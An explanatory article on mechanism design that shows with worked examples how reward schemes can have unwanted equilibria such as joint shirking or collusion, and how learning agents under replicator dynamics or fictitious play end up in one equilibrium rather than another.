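# Reward schemes with several Nash equilibria: how learning agents reach the wrong one

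## Reward schemes, equilibria and learning agents

A reward scheme is a rule that determines each agent's reward from what that agent and the others do or report. Examples include a sales team's shared bonus, the rules of an auction, and the reward signals that train a group of software agents on a common task. The scheme's designer wants a certain behaviour from the agents, such as effort or honest reporting. Economists call the study of such rules mechanism design. They most often test whether the desired behaviour is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies from which no agent gains by changing its own strategy alone.

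A reward scheme can make the desired behaviour a Nash equilibrium and still fail, because it may have a second equilibrium in which nobody does what the designer wanted and nobody gains by being the first to change. The payments alone do not determine which equilibrium the agents reach. This problem is most severe with learning agents, which adjust their behaviour based on the rewards they have received instead of computing an equilibrium in advance.

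### Two workers and a bonus

A small model of teamwork shows the problem. *Incentives and Discrimination* (Winter, 2003) models a project whose probability of success depends on the members' decisions about effort. *Rank Uncertainty in Organizations* (Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport, 2020) builds on this with a version that has two workers, each responsible for one task. Each worker completes the task for certain if they work, but only with probability *p* if they shirk. The project succeeds if both tasks get done. The firm sees only whether the project succeeds, so it cannot pay for effort directly and instead pays each worker a bonus *b* when the project succeeds.

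Let *p* be 0.5, so that the project succeeds with probability 1 if both work, 0.5 if one works, and 0.25 if neither does. Working costs a worker 1, in the same units as the bonus.

If the partner works, working earns *b* − 1 and shirking earns *b*/2, so working is a best reply if *b* is at least 2. If the partner shirks, working earns *b*/2 − 1 and shirking earns *b*/4, so working is a best reply only if *b* is at least 4.

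The two thresholds differ because the efforts are complements. Effort raises the chance of success by 0.5 if the partner works but by only 0.25 if the partner shirks, because a finished task is worth less when the other task is less likely to be finished. In the general version, with cost *c*, the thresholds are *c*/(1 − *p*) and *c*/(*p*(1 − *p*)), so the second is 1/*p* times the first. If a shirker finished the task only one time in ten, the thresholds would be about 1.1 and 11.1, with a wide range of bonuses between them.

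Now set the bonus at 3. Each cell below gives the first worker's expected reward, then the second's, after subtracting the cost of effort.

| | Second worker works | Second worker shirks |
|---|---|---|
| **First worker works** | 2, 2 | 0.5, 1.5 |
| **First worker shirks** | 1.5, 0.5 | 0.75, 0.75 |

If both work, a worker who switches to shirking drops from 2 to 1.5, so "both work" is an equilibrium. If both shirk, a worker who switches to working drops from 0.75 to 0.5, so "both shirk" is also an equilibrium. If one works and the other shirks, the outcome is not an equilibrium, because the shirker could go from 1.5 to 2 by working, and the one working could go from 0.5 to 0.75 by shirking.

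These are the two pure equilibria, in which nobody randomises. There is also a mixed one. If the partner works with probability *q*, working instead of shirking changes a worker's expected reward by *b*(1 + *q*)/4 − 1. At a bonus of 3, this is zero when *q* is one third, so two workers who each work at random a third of the time are also in equilibrium, and earn 1 each on average. The one-third figure is more useful as a threshold, because a worker should work if the partner works more often than that and shirk if the partner works less often.

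Both workers prefer the equilibrium in which they both work, and a firm that values the project enough to offer the bonus presumably does too. But the bonus does not rule out the equilibrium in which both shirk. Halac and colleagues point out that bonuses at or slightly above the lower threshold make joint effort an equilibrium without excluding joint shirking.

### Dominance, and two standards of success

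A dominant strategy is a best choice whatever the other agents do. It is strictly dominant if it always earns more than every alternative. It is weakly dominant if it never earns less than any alternative and earns more than each of them for at least some choices by the other agents. As the bonus rises, the two-worker scheme passes through every case.

| Bonus | Dominant action | Pure equilibria |
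|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | Shirk (strictly) | Both shirk |
| Exactly 2 | Shirk (weakly) | Both shirk; both work |
| Between 2 and 4 | None | Both shirk; both work |
| Exactly 4 | Work (weakly) | Both shirk; both work |
| Above 4 | Work (strictly) | Both work |

In the fourth row, where the bonus is exactly 4, working weakly dominates shirking, since it is never worse and is better whenever the partner works. Joint shirking is still an equilibrium, because an agent whose partner shirks earns 1 either way and gains nothing by switching. Weak dominance alone is therefore not enough to remove the unwanted equilibrium. A larger bonus removes it by making working strictly dominant.

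Economists say a scheme achieves partial implementation if the desired behaviour is one of its equilibria, and full implementation if every equilibrium gives the desired outcome. If there is only one equilibrium, full implementation is usually called unique implementation. Let *f*(*θ*) be the outcome the designer wants when the state of the world is *θ*. For full implementation, *Robust Implementation with Costly Information* (2021) requires the scheme's outcome to equal *f*(*θ*) in every state and under every equilibrium. Partial implementation requires only that one equilibrium does this. The two-worker scheme partially implements joint effort when the bonus is at least 2, and fully implements it only when the bonus is above 4.

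Terminology varies slightly. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the scientific background to that year's economics prize, uses "weak" implementation for schemes in which every equilibrium is optimal, and "full" for those that also make every optimum an equilibrium. The two are equivalent when the designer wants exactly one outcome, as here.

### Why the revelation principle guarantees only one good equilibrium

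Much of incentive design settles for the weaker standard, which is convenient because of the revelation principle. Any equilibrium outcome of any mechanism can also arise in a direct mechanism, where agents simply report their private information (their "type"), with honest reporting as an equilibrium. So a designer looking for the best scheme can search only the direct mechanisms where honesty is an equilibrium, instead of an unmanageable variety of games. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences credits this step with opening up design problems that would otherwise have been effectively intractable.

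The proof starts with any equilibrium of any mechanism, in which an agent of type *t* sends some message *m*(*t*). In a new mechanism, each agent reports a type, and reporting *t*′ has the same effect as sending *m*(*t*′) had in the old one. An agent of type *t* could have sent *m*(*t*′) in the old mechanism but would not have gained by it, so it does not gain by reporting *t*′ in the new one. Honest reporting is therefore an equilibrium, with the same outcome as before.

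Every comparison in that argument holds the other agents at the equilibrium picked in the first step, so the proof shows that honesty is a best reply when the others are honest, but not what is best when they lie. The new game can have equilibria that the old one lacked. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences states that the principle does not address multiple equilibria and that participants might end up playing a bad one. According to *Information About Other Players in Mechanism Design* (2024), it is well known that the direct mechanism generally has undesired equilibria, and full implementation means undermining each untruthful equilibrium that changes the outcome.

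The loss from reaching the wrong equilibrium can be large. In a double auction between one seller and one buyer, each names a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at a price in between. When valuations are drawn uniformly, one equilibrium achieves as much of the gains from trade as private information allows. The Academy's survey cites a 1989 result by Leininger, Linhart and Radner that the same auction has uncountably many other equilibria, with welfare ranging from that best level down to zero.

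The two workers have no private information to report, but the general form of the principle, due to Roger Myerson, also covers actions the designer cannot observe. In that form, the designer can recommend an action to each agent and check that each would follow the recommendation if the others did. For the workers, this check requires only that *b* be at least 2, and the threshold of 4 plays no part in it.

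Whitmeyer (2026), in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*, proves that restricting attention to truthful direct mechanisms is harmless in every environment only if the designer always assumes the best equilibrium when a mechanism has several. The result covers any consistent way of valuing such mechanisms, from assuming the worst equilibrium to assuming the best. Whitmeyer calls it a "principle of optimism".

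The simplest case in the proof is another coordination game. Two agents each have a type, 0 or 1, and each reports a 0 or a 1. Their payoffs are 0 if both tell the truth or both lie, and −1 if only one lies. Both outcomes with payoff 0 are strict equilibria, meaning that an agent who deviates alone does worse. The agents do equally well in either equilibrium, but the designer does better when they tell the truth.

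Whitmeyer then adds a third message. The payoffs make this message strictly better than any lie, and once lying is eliminated, they make honesty strictly better than the third message. This process of removing dominated strategies in rounds, called iterated dominance, leaves honesty as the only equilibrium. A direct mechanism cannot achieve this because it allows only as many reports as there are types, and the designer's best outcome already uses all of them. Translating the three-message scheme into a direct one keeps its good equilibrium but brings back the lying equilibrium.

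Whitmeyer shows that unrestricted payments can solve this problem when each agent cares only about its own type, types are independent, and payoffs are additive in money. The designer can then come arbitrarily close to any equilibrium payoff with a direct mechanism in which honest reporting is the only equilibrium. Without such payments, using a direct mechanism still means assuming, optimistically, that agents will play the honest equilibrium.

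Self-interest will not necessarily lead agents to the good equilibrium, because the definition of partial implementation does not require that equilibrium to be better for them. It is better for the two workers, who get 2 in it rather than 0.75, but Whitmeyer's two agents are indifferent between honesty and lying. In *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms* (2026), the agents' shared interest can even favour the wrong outcome. A contract in that paper asks workers for reports and has an equilibrium in dominant strategies that leads to results the designer did not intend. The paper considers it plausible that workers who care only about their payoffs will coordinate on an outcome that is better for all of them, if individual incentives support it. A cleverer contract would not help within the standard framework, because any mechanism that robustly implements the intended rule must also implement the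 unintended one.

### What a learning agent can and cannot use

The usual argument for an equilibrium scheme is that each agent complies because the others do. This argument might hold for people who have read the rules and trust one another to have read them, because they can see that joint effort brings the highest reward and expect their partners to see it too.

A learning agent here tries actions, receives rewards, and increasingly chooses the actions that bring higher rewards, without reasoning from the rules. Suppose two such agents enter the scheme with a bonus of 3, both mostly shirking and each working one time in ten as an experiment. An agent then earns 0.65 on average when it works and 0.825 when it shirks, so both learn to avoid working. Working would be the better choice if the partner worked more than one-third of the time, but neither agent can bring that about alone without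 accepting a lower reward in the meantime.

In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, a monograph that translates between game theory and reinforcement learning (training by reward), Garrido-Merchán (2026) attributes the problem to two uses of one concept. Game theorists treat an equilibrium as a set of mutually consistent strategies, without claiming that players will reach it. Reinforcement learning researchers tend to treat a solution as what an algorithm should converge to. Garrido-Merchán argues that Nash equilibrium works well as a consistency condition but poorly as a target for learning.

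At a bonus of 3, an agent's best action depends on what its partner does. If the partner always works, the agent gets 2 for working and 1.5 for shirking. If the partner always shirks, the agent gets 0.5 for working and 0.75 for shirking. A strictly dominant action would be best in both cases, so the agent could learn it from its own rewards without knowing anything about the partner. During learning, the partner's behavior also changes as it adjusts to the agent.

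The equilibrium the pair reaches therefore depends on where they start and how they learn. Garrido-Merchán warns that, for this reason, "converged to a Nash equilibrium" does not describe how well the agents perform. In the two-worker game, the reward per agent at equilibrium can be 2, 1 or 0.75.

### The contrast with a single agent

This problem does not arise with one agent and one reward function. Such an agent may have several optimal policies (a policy is a rule for choosing actions), but they all earn the same reward. Garrido-Merchán shows that with one agent, the definition of Nash equilibrium reduces to ordinary optimality. In the standard model of sequential decisions, a procedure of repeated improvement also converges to the same optimal value from any starting point, provided the model is known.

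The two-worker project becomes a one-agent problem if a single agent controls both tasks, bears both costs and collects both bonuses, which total 6. This agent earns 1.5 by neglecting both tasks, 2 by working on one and 4 by working on both, so each step towards full effort raises its reward. Two separate workers face the same totals, but when the first starts to work, that worker's reward falls from 0.75 to 0.5 while the partner's rises from 0.75 to 1.5. Neither will therefore start alone, even though doing so would raise their joint reward from 1.5 to 2.

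A single learner can fail because it explores too little and stops short of the optimum, or because the reward function does not describe what the designer wanted. In the first case, the agent could earn more by changing its own behaviour, so further search can in principle find the improvement. The workers' bonus does not have the second problem, since the outcome that pays both workers most is the one the firm wants. Two agents that have learned to shirk do not have the first problem either, because each is already playing its best reply to the other and cannot earn more by changing its own behaviour alone. Training either one further against the same partner will only reinforce the shirking.

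## Why reward schemes have equilibria their designer did not want

A reward scheme has an unwanted equilibrium if, once agents have departed from the intended behaviour together, none of them would gain by returning to it alone. Complementary efforts, pay that compares agents, mutual reporting and repeated play can all cause this. None of these is unusual, and a good designer would choose two of them on purpose.

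### Efforts that depend on one another

The two workers' efforts in the previous section were complements, meaning that each gained more from working if the other worked too. *Explicit and Implicit Incentives for Multiple Agents* (Glover, 2012), a survey of contracts for several agents, gives the example of an interdisciplinary project, where one member's work is most productive if the others do their share.

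The problem gets worse quickly as the team grows. Suppose the project has *n* workers with one task each, and succeeds only if every task is finished. Effort still costs 1, and a shirker still finishes half the time. If all the others work, one worker's effort raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 1, so a bonus of 2 makes joint effort an equilibrium in a team of any size. If all the others shirk, the same effort raises the chance by only 0.5ⁿ, so working is worthwhile only if the bonus is at least 2ⁿ. This threshold is 8 for three workers, 32 for five and 1,024 for ten. At any bonus between 2 and 2ⁿ, "everyone works" and "everyone shirks" are both equilibria.

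A designer can also create complementarity without meaning to. Glover describes a model in which the firm tends to rescue its managers when early signals suggest that both of their projects will fail. If one manager is careless, the other then has more reason to be careless too, because the firm is likely to step in if both projects seem to be failing. The managers can therefore reach an equilibrium in which both are careless, even if there is another in which both are diligent.

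### Pay that compares agents

Firms compare agents to filter out luck. If two divisions sell in the same market, one division's success reveals more about its manager when the other division fails than when the market is booming. But managers whose pay depends on a comparison can together lower the standard they are judged against.

Glover illustrates the problem with a numerical example that follows Mookherjee's *Optimal Incentive Schemes with Many Agents* (1984). Two managers each choose whether to work, at a cost of 1, and each receives a bonus only if they succeed and the other fails. The probability of that outcome depends on both managers' choices.

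| | Other manager works | Other manager shirks |
|---|---|---|
| **Manager works** | 10% | 15% |
| **Manager shirks** | 0% | 10% |

A bonus of 10 is just enough to make joint effort an equilibrium. A manager whose colleague works earns 0 on average by working (10% of 10, minus the cost of 1) and also 0 by shirking, because a shirker never outdoes a colleague who works. If both shirk, however, each outdoes the other one time in ten and earns 1 on average, with no cost of effort. A manager who then started to work would drop to 0.5. Joint shirking is therefore an equilibrium too, and both managers prefer it.

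Working becomes dominant when the bonus reaches 20, and strictly dominant above 20. The firm's expected payment to each working manager then rises from 1 to 2.

Comparative pay does not always have this effect. Suppose that each division succeeds with probability 0.75 if its manager works and 0.25 if not, and that the two divisions' results are independent. Working then raises a manager's chance of succeeding alone by 0.125 if the colleague works and by 0.375 if the colleague shirks, because a shirking colleague fails more often. A bonus just above 8 for succeeding alone therefore makes working strictly dominant. Glover shows that the same holds if the only link between the divisions is a common shock that sometimes makes both succeed. Whether comparative pay creates a bad equilibrium depends on how the agents' results are related, which a designer may not know precisely.

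### Agents who report on one another

A designer who cannot observe the facts can ask several agents who know them. *Implementation Theory* (Maskin and Sjostrom, 2002) considers at least three agents who all know the true state of the world, and a designer who ignores a single dissenting report. Honest reporting by everyone is an equilibrium because no agent can change the outcome alone, but many kinds of dishonest reporting are equilibria for the same reason.

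Suppose three engineers know whether a machine is safe, and their employer follows the majority report. When two of them give the same report, the third cannot change the decision. The engineers could all tell the truth, all report the opposite, all report "safe" every time, or all report "unsafe" every time. All four patterns are equilibria, whatever the engineers want to happen to the machine. Paying them to agree would only make each pattern more stable.

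Monitoring effort has the same weakness. If a firm asks two workers to report each other's shirking but gives them nothing for doing so, both can shirk and keep quiet, and neither gains by speaking up.

### Repeated play

Repetition can add equilibria even to a scheme with a dominant action. In the earlier example of two independent divisions, with a bonus just above 8, both managers work in a single round and earn about 0.5 each. If only one works, that manager earns about 3.5 and the other about 0.5, so managers who take turns working average about 2 per round.

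A manager could gain slightly by working in a round when it was their turn to shirk. But if the colleague responds by working in every later round, both return to a payoff of 0.5, and each loses about 1.5 per round. This threat keeps the arrangement going if the managers care enough about the future. The firm pays about 5 in bonuses each round to have one manager working, when it expected to pay 3 to have both working. Glover identifies such turn-taking as a persistent weakness of comparative pay in long relationships.

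The general result is called the folk theorem. If play has no fixed end and the agents are patient enough, they can sustain almost any achievable combination of average rewards that gives each agent more than it could secure if the others did their worst against it. In this example a manager can secure about 0.5, the same reward it gets from the intended behaviour, so every other sustainable arrangement gives both managers more. Pricing algorithms that compete in the same market day after day play a repeated game of this kind.

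The theorem shows only that such equilibria exist. It assumes strategies that respond to the history of play, and it does not show whether agents would find such strategies by trial and error. The extra equilibria are not always harmful. Glover describes contracts that reward joint results and leave colleagues to punish one another's shirking by switching to a worse equilibrium.

### How the problem appeared in optimal contracts

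Economists encountered unwanted equilibria while looking for the cheapest contract. *Optimal incentive contracts with multiple agents* (Demski and Sappington, 1984) studies a firm with two agents who each know their own productivity and have partial information about the other's. In Glover's version, the agents are division managers with high or low costs. The firm wants a large output from a low-cost manager and a small one from a high-cost manager, but a low-cost manager is tempted to pretend to have high costs and work less. Because the managers' costs are correlated, the firm can discourage this by paying less for a small output when the other manager produces a large one.

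In an example with invented figures, pay and effort are measured in the same units, and each manager believes there is a 0.8 probability that the other has the same costs.

| | Pay if other output is large | Pay if other output is small | Effort, low-cost manager | Effort, high-cost manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Large output** | 10 | 10 | 4 | 8 |
| **Small output** | 6.5 | 9 | 1 | 3 |

Suppose the other manager behaves as intended. A low-cost manager earns 6 from a large output and 0.8 × 6.5 + 0.2 × 9 − 1 = 6 from a small one. The two payoffs are equal, as they are under the cheapest contract, so the manager gains nothing by producing the small output. A high-cost manager earns 5.5 from a small output and 2 from a large one.

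If both managers always produce the small output, the lower payment of 6.5 never applies, so a low-cost manager earns 8 and a high-cost manager 6. Neither gains by switching to a large output, and both types are better off than under the intended behaviour. The firm can no longer save money by comparing the managers' outputs, because neither manager ever produces a large one.

Demski and Sappington propose making honesty a dominant strategy for one manager and a best reply to honesty for the other. In the example, the firm could raise the first manager's pay for a large output to just over 12 when the second produces a small one. The first manager would then behave as intended whatever the second did, and the second could no longer count on receiving 9. This costs the firm money because dominance is a stricter condition than equilibrium. Mookherjee found a similar difficulty where the hidden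 factor is effort. He derives the conditions under which comparative pay is optimal, assuming that the agents will play the intended Nash equilibrium, and ends by discussing problems with that assumption.

Ma, Moore and Turnbull (1988), in *Stopping agents from "cheating"*, showed that the firm can make the intended equilibrium the only one at no extra cost. In their contract, the firm offers one agent extra output levels, which that agent can use to signal how far the other is cheating.

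Glover gives a variant that works like a bet. The first manager may produce a fraction *r* of the small output, with *r* slightly below 1. This manager's pay is adjusted for the lighter effort, and the manager also wins 0.2*r* if the second manager's output is small or loses 0.8 if it is large. Against an honest colleague, a high-cost manager expects 0.8 × 0.2*r* − 0.2 × 0.8 from the bet, which is negative because *r* is below 1. Against a colleague who always produces the small output, the manager is sure to gain 0.2*r*. A high-cost manager therefore takes the bet only if the colleague is cheating, which breaks the collusive equilibrium. The bet costs the firm nothing in the honest equilibrium because nobody takes it.

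### What Maskin's theorem requires

These repairs were designed for particular contracts. Eric Maskin had asked more generally for which goals full implementation is possible. His paper circulated from 1977 and appeared as *Nash Equilibrium and Welfare Optimality* in 1999.

In his Nobel lecture, *Mechanism Design*, Maskin (2007) explains why reward schemes have unwanted equilibria, using the example of an energy authority that must choose one fuel for two consumers, Alice and Bob. The consumers know which of two states holds, but the authority does not. It wants oil in state 1 and gas in state 2, because in each state that fuel is the first or second choice of both consumers.

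| Ranking | Alice, state 1 | Bob, state 1 | Alice, state 2 | Bob, state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Gas | Nuclear | Nuclear | Oil |
| Second | Oil | Oil | Gas | Gas |
| Third | Coal | Coal | Coal | Coal |
| Fourth | Nuclear | Gas | Oil | Nuclear |

The authority can't rely on asking Alice and Bob for the state, because in both states Alice prefers gas to oil and Bob prefers oil to gas. It can instead let Alice choose "top" or "bottom" while Bob chooses "left" or "right". Top-left gives oil, top-right coal, bottom-left nuclear power and bottom-right gas. In state 1, left is dominant for Bob, and Alice's best reply is top, so the result is oil. In state 2, bottom is dominant for Alice, and Bob's best reply is right, so the result is gas. Each state therefore has only one equilibrium, which gives the outcome the authority wants.

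In a variant of the example, Bob keeps his state 1 ranking in both states, and Alice's ranking changes in state 2 only in that she puts nuclear power above coal. The authority wants oil in state 1 and nuclear power in state 2. No scheme can fully implement this. If one did, it would have an equilibrium that leads to oil in state 1. Bob would have no reason to deviate from it in state 2, because his preferences are the same. Alice would deviate only to get gas, the one fuel she prefers to oil, but she also preferred gas in state 1 and could not get it by deviating. The same strategies would therefore still be an equilibrium in state 2, where they would lead to oil instead of nuclear power.

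Monotonicity fails here. Let *L*ᵢ(*a*, *θ*) be the set of outcomes that agent *i* likes no better than *a* in state *θ*. A goal is monotonic if, whenever *a* is desired in *θ* and *L*ᵢ(*a*, *θ*) is contained in *L*ᵢ(*a*, *θ*′) for every agent, *a* is also desired in *θ*′. This means a desired outcome must stay desired when the state changes, unless it drops in some agent's ranking.

The proof that monotonicity is necessary follows the argument about Alice. In an equilibrium that gives *a* in state *θ*, everything an agent can obtain by deviating lies in *L*ᵢ(*a*, *θ*). If *L*ᵢ(*a*, *θ*) is contained in *L*ᵢ(*a*, *θ*′) for every agent, no agent has a profitable deviation in *θ*′ either. The same strategies are then an equilibrium in *θ*′, so full implementation requires *a* to be acceptable there too.

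### Removing bad equilibria with an integer game

Maskin also proved a near-converse. With at least three agents, monotonicity is sufficient if the goal also satisfies "no veto power", meaning an outcome is acceptable whenever all agents, or all but one, rank it first. The proof constructs a scheme in which each agent announces a state, an outcome and a whole number. Maskin and Sjostrom set out the scheme in three rules.

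1. If all agents announce the same state and an outcome desired in that state, they get the outcome.
2. If exactly one agent dissents from such an agreement and proposes another outcome, the designer grants it only if the dissenter would be no better off with it in the state the others announced. Otherwise the agreed outcome stands.
3. In all other cases the numbers select a winner, who gets the outcome that he or she announced.

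If everyone tells the truth, no agent can gain by dissenting, so honesty is an equilibrium. Suppose instead that everyone agrees on a false state and on an outcome that is wrong in the true state. By monotonicity, some agent must prefer another outcome that would have been no improvement for them in the false state. Under the second rule, that agent can get this outcome by asking for it, so the false agreement is not an equilibrium.

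The third rule deals with disagreement. In the classic integer game, the agent who names the highest number wins. Any dissatisfied agent can name a higher number, so play can stop only at an outcome that nearly everyone ranks first. The no-veto-power condition makes such an outcome acceptable. Maskin and Sjostrom use a finite variant, the modulo game, in which the agents choose numbers from 1 to *n* and the remainder of the sum divided by *n* determines the winner.

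Jackson (1992), in *Implementation in Undominated Strategies*, criticises these constructions as "tail-chasing". An agent can win by naming any number above the others' highest, but the agents it beats can then do the same. As long as they want different outcomes, no set of numbers is a best reply for all of them at once, and the same is true of the modulo game. Disagreement is therefore not an equilibrium, but the definition of equilibrium doesn't determine what the agents do instead. Under Glover's bet, a manager whose colleague is cheating has no best reply at all, because a value of *r* closer to 1 is always better but *r* cannot equal 1.

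Glover's preferred alternative lets agents reveal that they shirked. In the example with the bonus of 10, each manager also forecasts success or failure. A small payment makes it best for a manager who works to forecast success and for one who shirks to forecast failure. A manager's bonus is just above 10 if the colleague forecasts success and just above 20 if the colleague forecasts failure. Iterated dominance first eliminates dishonest forecasts, then shirking. The firm's costs stay close to those of the cheapest contract.

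But the firm saves money by keeping the extra payments small, and the incentive to work is then tiny. If the payments are of size *ε*, working beats shirking by only 0.2*ε* when the colleague works and 0.1*ε* when the colleague shirks. An agent that learns from a bonus of 10 or nothing would struggle to detect a difference that small.

### Do adaptive agents reach the right equilibrium?

Maskin and Sjostrom acknowledge that theorists have not settled how agents come to play a particular equilibrium. They cite a 1986 result by Jordan that schemes implementing competitive market outcomes are not generally stable when agents continuously adjust their strategies. They are also wary of models of naive adjustment, because a fully rational agent would exploit the others' naivety. This objection is weaker for agents that do adjust naively.

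Cabrales tested Maskin's scheme on such agents in *Adaptive Dynamics and the Implementation Problem with Complete Information* (working paper 1996, journal article 1999). The agents play repeatedly, and one agent at a time may switch to another message. The agent has a positive probability of switching to any message that does at least as well against current play, and never switches to a worse one. Under somewhat stronger conditions than Maskin's, play reaches a desired outcome with probability one and stays there.

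The integer game helps because disagreement always leaves some agents unhappy, and they can announce the truth while naming a high number to get their favourite outcome. Honest messages accumulate until the agents agree. Cabrales then replaces the integer game with a common penalty for widespread disagreement. The new scheme has many bad equilibria, in which everyone suffers the penalty and nobody can escape it alone, but they are unstable. Because every message brings the same penalty, agents switch between messages without becoming worse off, until a single change completes an honest agreement.

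This escape depends on agents switching between equally good messages. An agent that moved only for a strict gain could stay in the penalty equilibrium indefinitely. Such switching can also lead agents away from the desired outcome, as Cabrales shows for a scheme by Abreu and Matsushima that relies on removing weakly dominated strategies. Agents in that scheme can reach the desired outcome, but then one of them can change a report without lowering its reward, the others adjust to it, and the group can drift to a wrong outcome.

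Cabrales and Serrano (2011), in *Implementation in adaptive better-response dynamics*, study which goals any scheme could achieve with agents of this kind. Their necessary condition, quasimonotonicity, is Maskin's condition with "strictly worse" in place of "no better". With at least three agents, it is also sufficient if, for every desired outcome, each agent can be punished with something strictly worse. The same two conditions characterise implementation in strict equilibria, where an agent who deviates alone always loses.

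Strictness matters because these agents drift between options they value equally. Suppose the designer accepts any outcome unless another is strictly better for everyone. Two of three agents prefer *y* to *x*, and the third is indifferent, so *x* is acceptable. For play to settle on *x*, the third agent must be unable to switch the outcome to *y*, since an indifferent agent would eventually do so. If that agent comes to prefer *y*, *x* is no longer acceptable, but play can still settle there because the agent still cannot switch the outcome to *y*. Maskin's theorem covers this goal, yet no scheme can achieve it with agents who drift.

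Cabrales and Serrano also report a 2003 laboratory experiment in which a similar scheme produced the desired outcome 80% of the time but performed substantially worse without the punishments. In their companion paper, *Stochastically stable implementation* (2011), they allow for random mistakes and obtain positive results for certain efficient goals with at least five agents.

The agents in these models still know more than a typical trial-and-error learner. They can tell which untried messages would do at least as well as their own current one against the others' current messages, whereas an agent that sees only its own reward must try them to find out. Even with three agents, three possible states and four outcomes, Cabrales and Serrano's scheme gives each agent 144 messages, which makes nearly three million combinations. Their theorem guarantees that play will eventually settle on a desired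 outcome, but does not limit how long this takes.

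## How learning settles on one equilibrium among several

The two-worker project is simple enough that we can work out exactly how the starting point and the learning rule determine which equilibrium the workers reach. As before, effort costs 1, a shirker finishes the task half the time, and each worker receives a bonus *b* if the project succeeds.

### The tipping point

Replicator dynamics is a model of learning in which strategies that earn more than the population average become more common. It comes from biology, where successful strategies leave more offspring, but it also describes agents that copy successful colleagues or gradually repeat whatever has paid off. If *xᵢ* is the share of the population using strategy *i*, *fᵢ* is that strategy's average reward, and *f̄* is the average reward across the population, then

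d*xᵢ*/d*t* = *xᵢ*(*fᵢ* − *f̄*).

Imagine a large population of workers who meet a new partner at random for each project. A share *x* of them work and the rest shirk. Working then earns *b*(1 + *x*)/2 − 1 on average, and shirking earns *b*(1 + *x*)/4. With these rewards, the equation becomes

d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)[*b*(1 + *x*)/4 − 1].

The factor *x*(1 − *x*) affects only the speed of change, which is slow when nearly everyone is doing the same thing. The bracket gives the direction. It is positive, so that working spreads, when

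*x* > 4/*b* − 1.

At a bonus of 3, this tipping point is the one-third threshold found earlier. If 30% of the population work, working earns 0.95 and shirking earns 0.975, so the share who work falls towards zero. If 40% work, working earns 1.10 and shirking earns 1.05, so the share rises towards 100%.

The basin of attraction of an equilibrium is the set of starting points from which learning ends there. For joint work, the basin is every share above the tipping point.

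| Bonus | Tipping point | Size of the basin for working | Reward if all work | Reward if all shirk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2.2 | 82% | 18% | 1.20 | 0.55 |
| 2.5 | 60% | 40% | 1.50 | 0.63 |
| 2.67 | 50% | 50% | 1.67 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 33% | 67% | 2.00 | 0.75 |
| 3.5 | 14% | 86% | 2.50 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0% | 100% | 3.00 | 1.00 |

A bonus of exactly 2 makes joint work a Nash equilibrium, but one with almost no basin of attraction, because if even a small share of the population shirks, shirking earns more and spreads. A bonus of 2.2, which adds a 10% margin, still needs 82% of workers to be working before learning begins. A bonus that barely meets the Nash condition is therefore nearly useless if agents have to find the equilibrium by learning.

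The tipping point reaches 50% at a bonus of 8/3, or about 2.67. Above that bonus, working is risk-dominant, meaning it is the better action against a partner who is equally likely to work or shirk; below it, shirking is risk-dominant. At every bonus in the table, joint work is the payoff-dominant equilibrium, the one that gives every agent more than any other equilibrium does. The two criteria therefore select different equilibria when the bonus is between 2 and 8/3.

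They disagree because the tipping point depends on the loss from guessing wrong, not on how good each equilibrium is. At a bonus of 2.5, a worker who shirks when the partner works gets 1.25 instead of 1.5, a loss of 0.25. A worker who works when the partner shirks gets 0.25 instead of 0.625, a loss of 0.375. Because working by mistake loses more, working is the better choice only if the chance that the partner works is above 60% (0.375/0.625). If the firm also gave each worker a prize whenever the partner worked, joint work would become more attractive to everyone, but the tipping point would stay at 60% because a worker would get the prize whether they worked or shirked.

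Larger teams have higher tipping points. For the project with *n* tasks, where success requires all of them, the same calculation gives 2(2/*b*)^(1/(*n* − 1)) − 1. At a bonus of 3, joint work is an equilibrium for teams of two, three, five and ten workers, but the tipping point is 33% for two workers, 63% for three, 81% for five and 91% for ten.

### Two learners with separate starting points

Two agents that learn together may have different probabilities of working, *x* and *y*. Each follows the equation above, with its partner's probability inside the bracket. An agent that starts by working often can make up for one that rarely works. At a bonus of 3, if one agent starts by working 60% of the time, the pair reaches joint work as long as the other starts above about 13%. If one starts at 10%, the other must start above about 65%.

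*Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games* (Panageas and Piliouras, 2014) calculates the size of each equilibrium's basin of attraction in a stag hunt. In this game, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Hunting hare is risk-dominant, and its basin covers 73.64% of all pairs of starting probabilities. The other 26.36% lead to the stag, apart from a dividing line of zero area.

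The same percentages apply to the two workers, because the shape of the basins depends only on the tipping point. The basin for joint work is 73.64% at a bonus of 3, and 26.36% at a bonus of 2.4, where the tipping point is two thirds.

Panageas and Piliouras use these basins to weight the equilibria, which gives an average result instead of a best or worst case. If all starting points are equally likely, the workers' average reward is about 1.67 at a bonus of 3, compared with 2 in the good equilibrium. At a bonus of 2.4, it is about 0.81, compared with 1.4. Agents that begin with a habit of shirking will do worse, and Panageas and Piliouras note that their method allows any other distribution of starting points.

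### Best replies and fictitious play

Replicator learners need to observe only their own rewards. An agent that can see its partner's actions and knows its own payoffs can instead calculate a best reply. The simplest such agent plays the best reply to its partner's last action.

At any bonus between 2 and 4, two such agents stay at joint work or joint shirking if they start there. But if one works and the other shirks in the first round, each responds by doing what its partner just did, so they swap roles. If they keep responding at the same time, they will swap again in every round and never reach an equilibrium.

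In fictitious play, agents use a longer memory. Each assumes that its partner will keep acting with the frequencies observed so far, and chooses the best reply to them. After the same unlucky start, the agents swap roles once, so each has seen the other work in one round out of two. At a bonus of 3, this 50% frequency is above the tipping point, so both work from the third round on. At a bonus of 2.5, the tipping point is 60%, so both shirk from the third round on.

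A long memory also makes joint shirking hard to escape. After 100 rounds of it at a bonus of 3, an agent would have to see its partner work for more than 50 rounds before changing its own behaviour, or more than 150 rounds at a bonus of 2.5. Nothing in fictitious play would lead the partner to keep working for lower rewards for that long.

### Rare mistakes and the very long run

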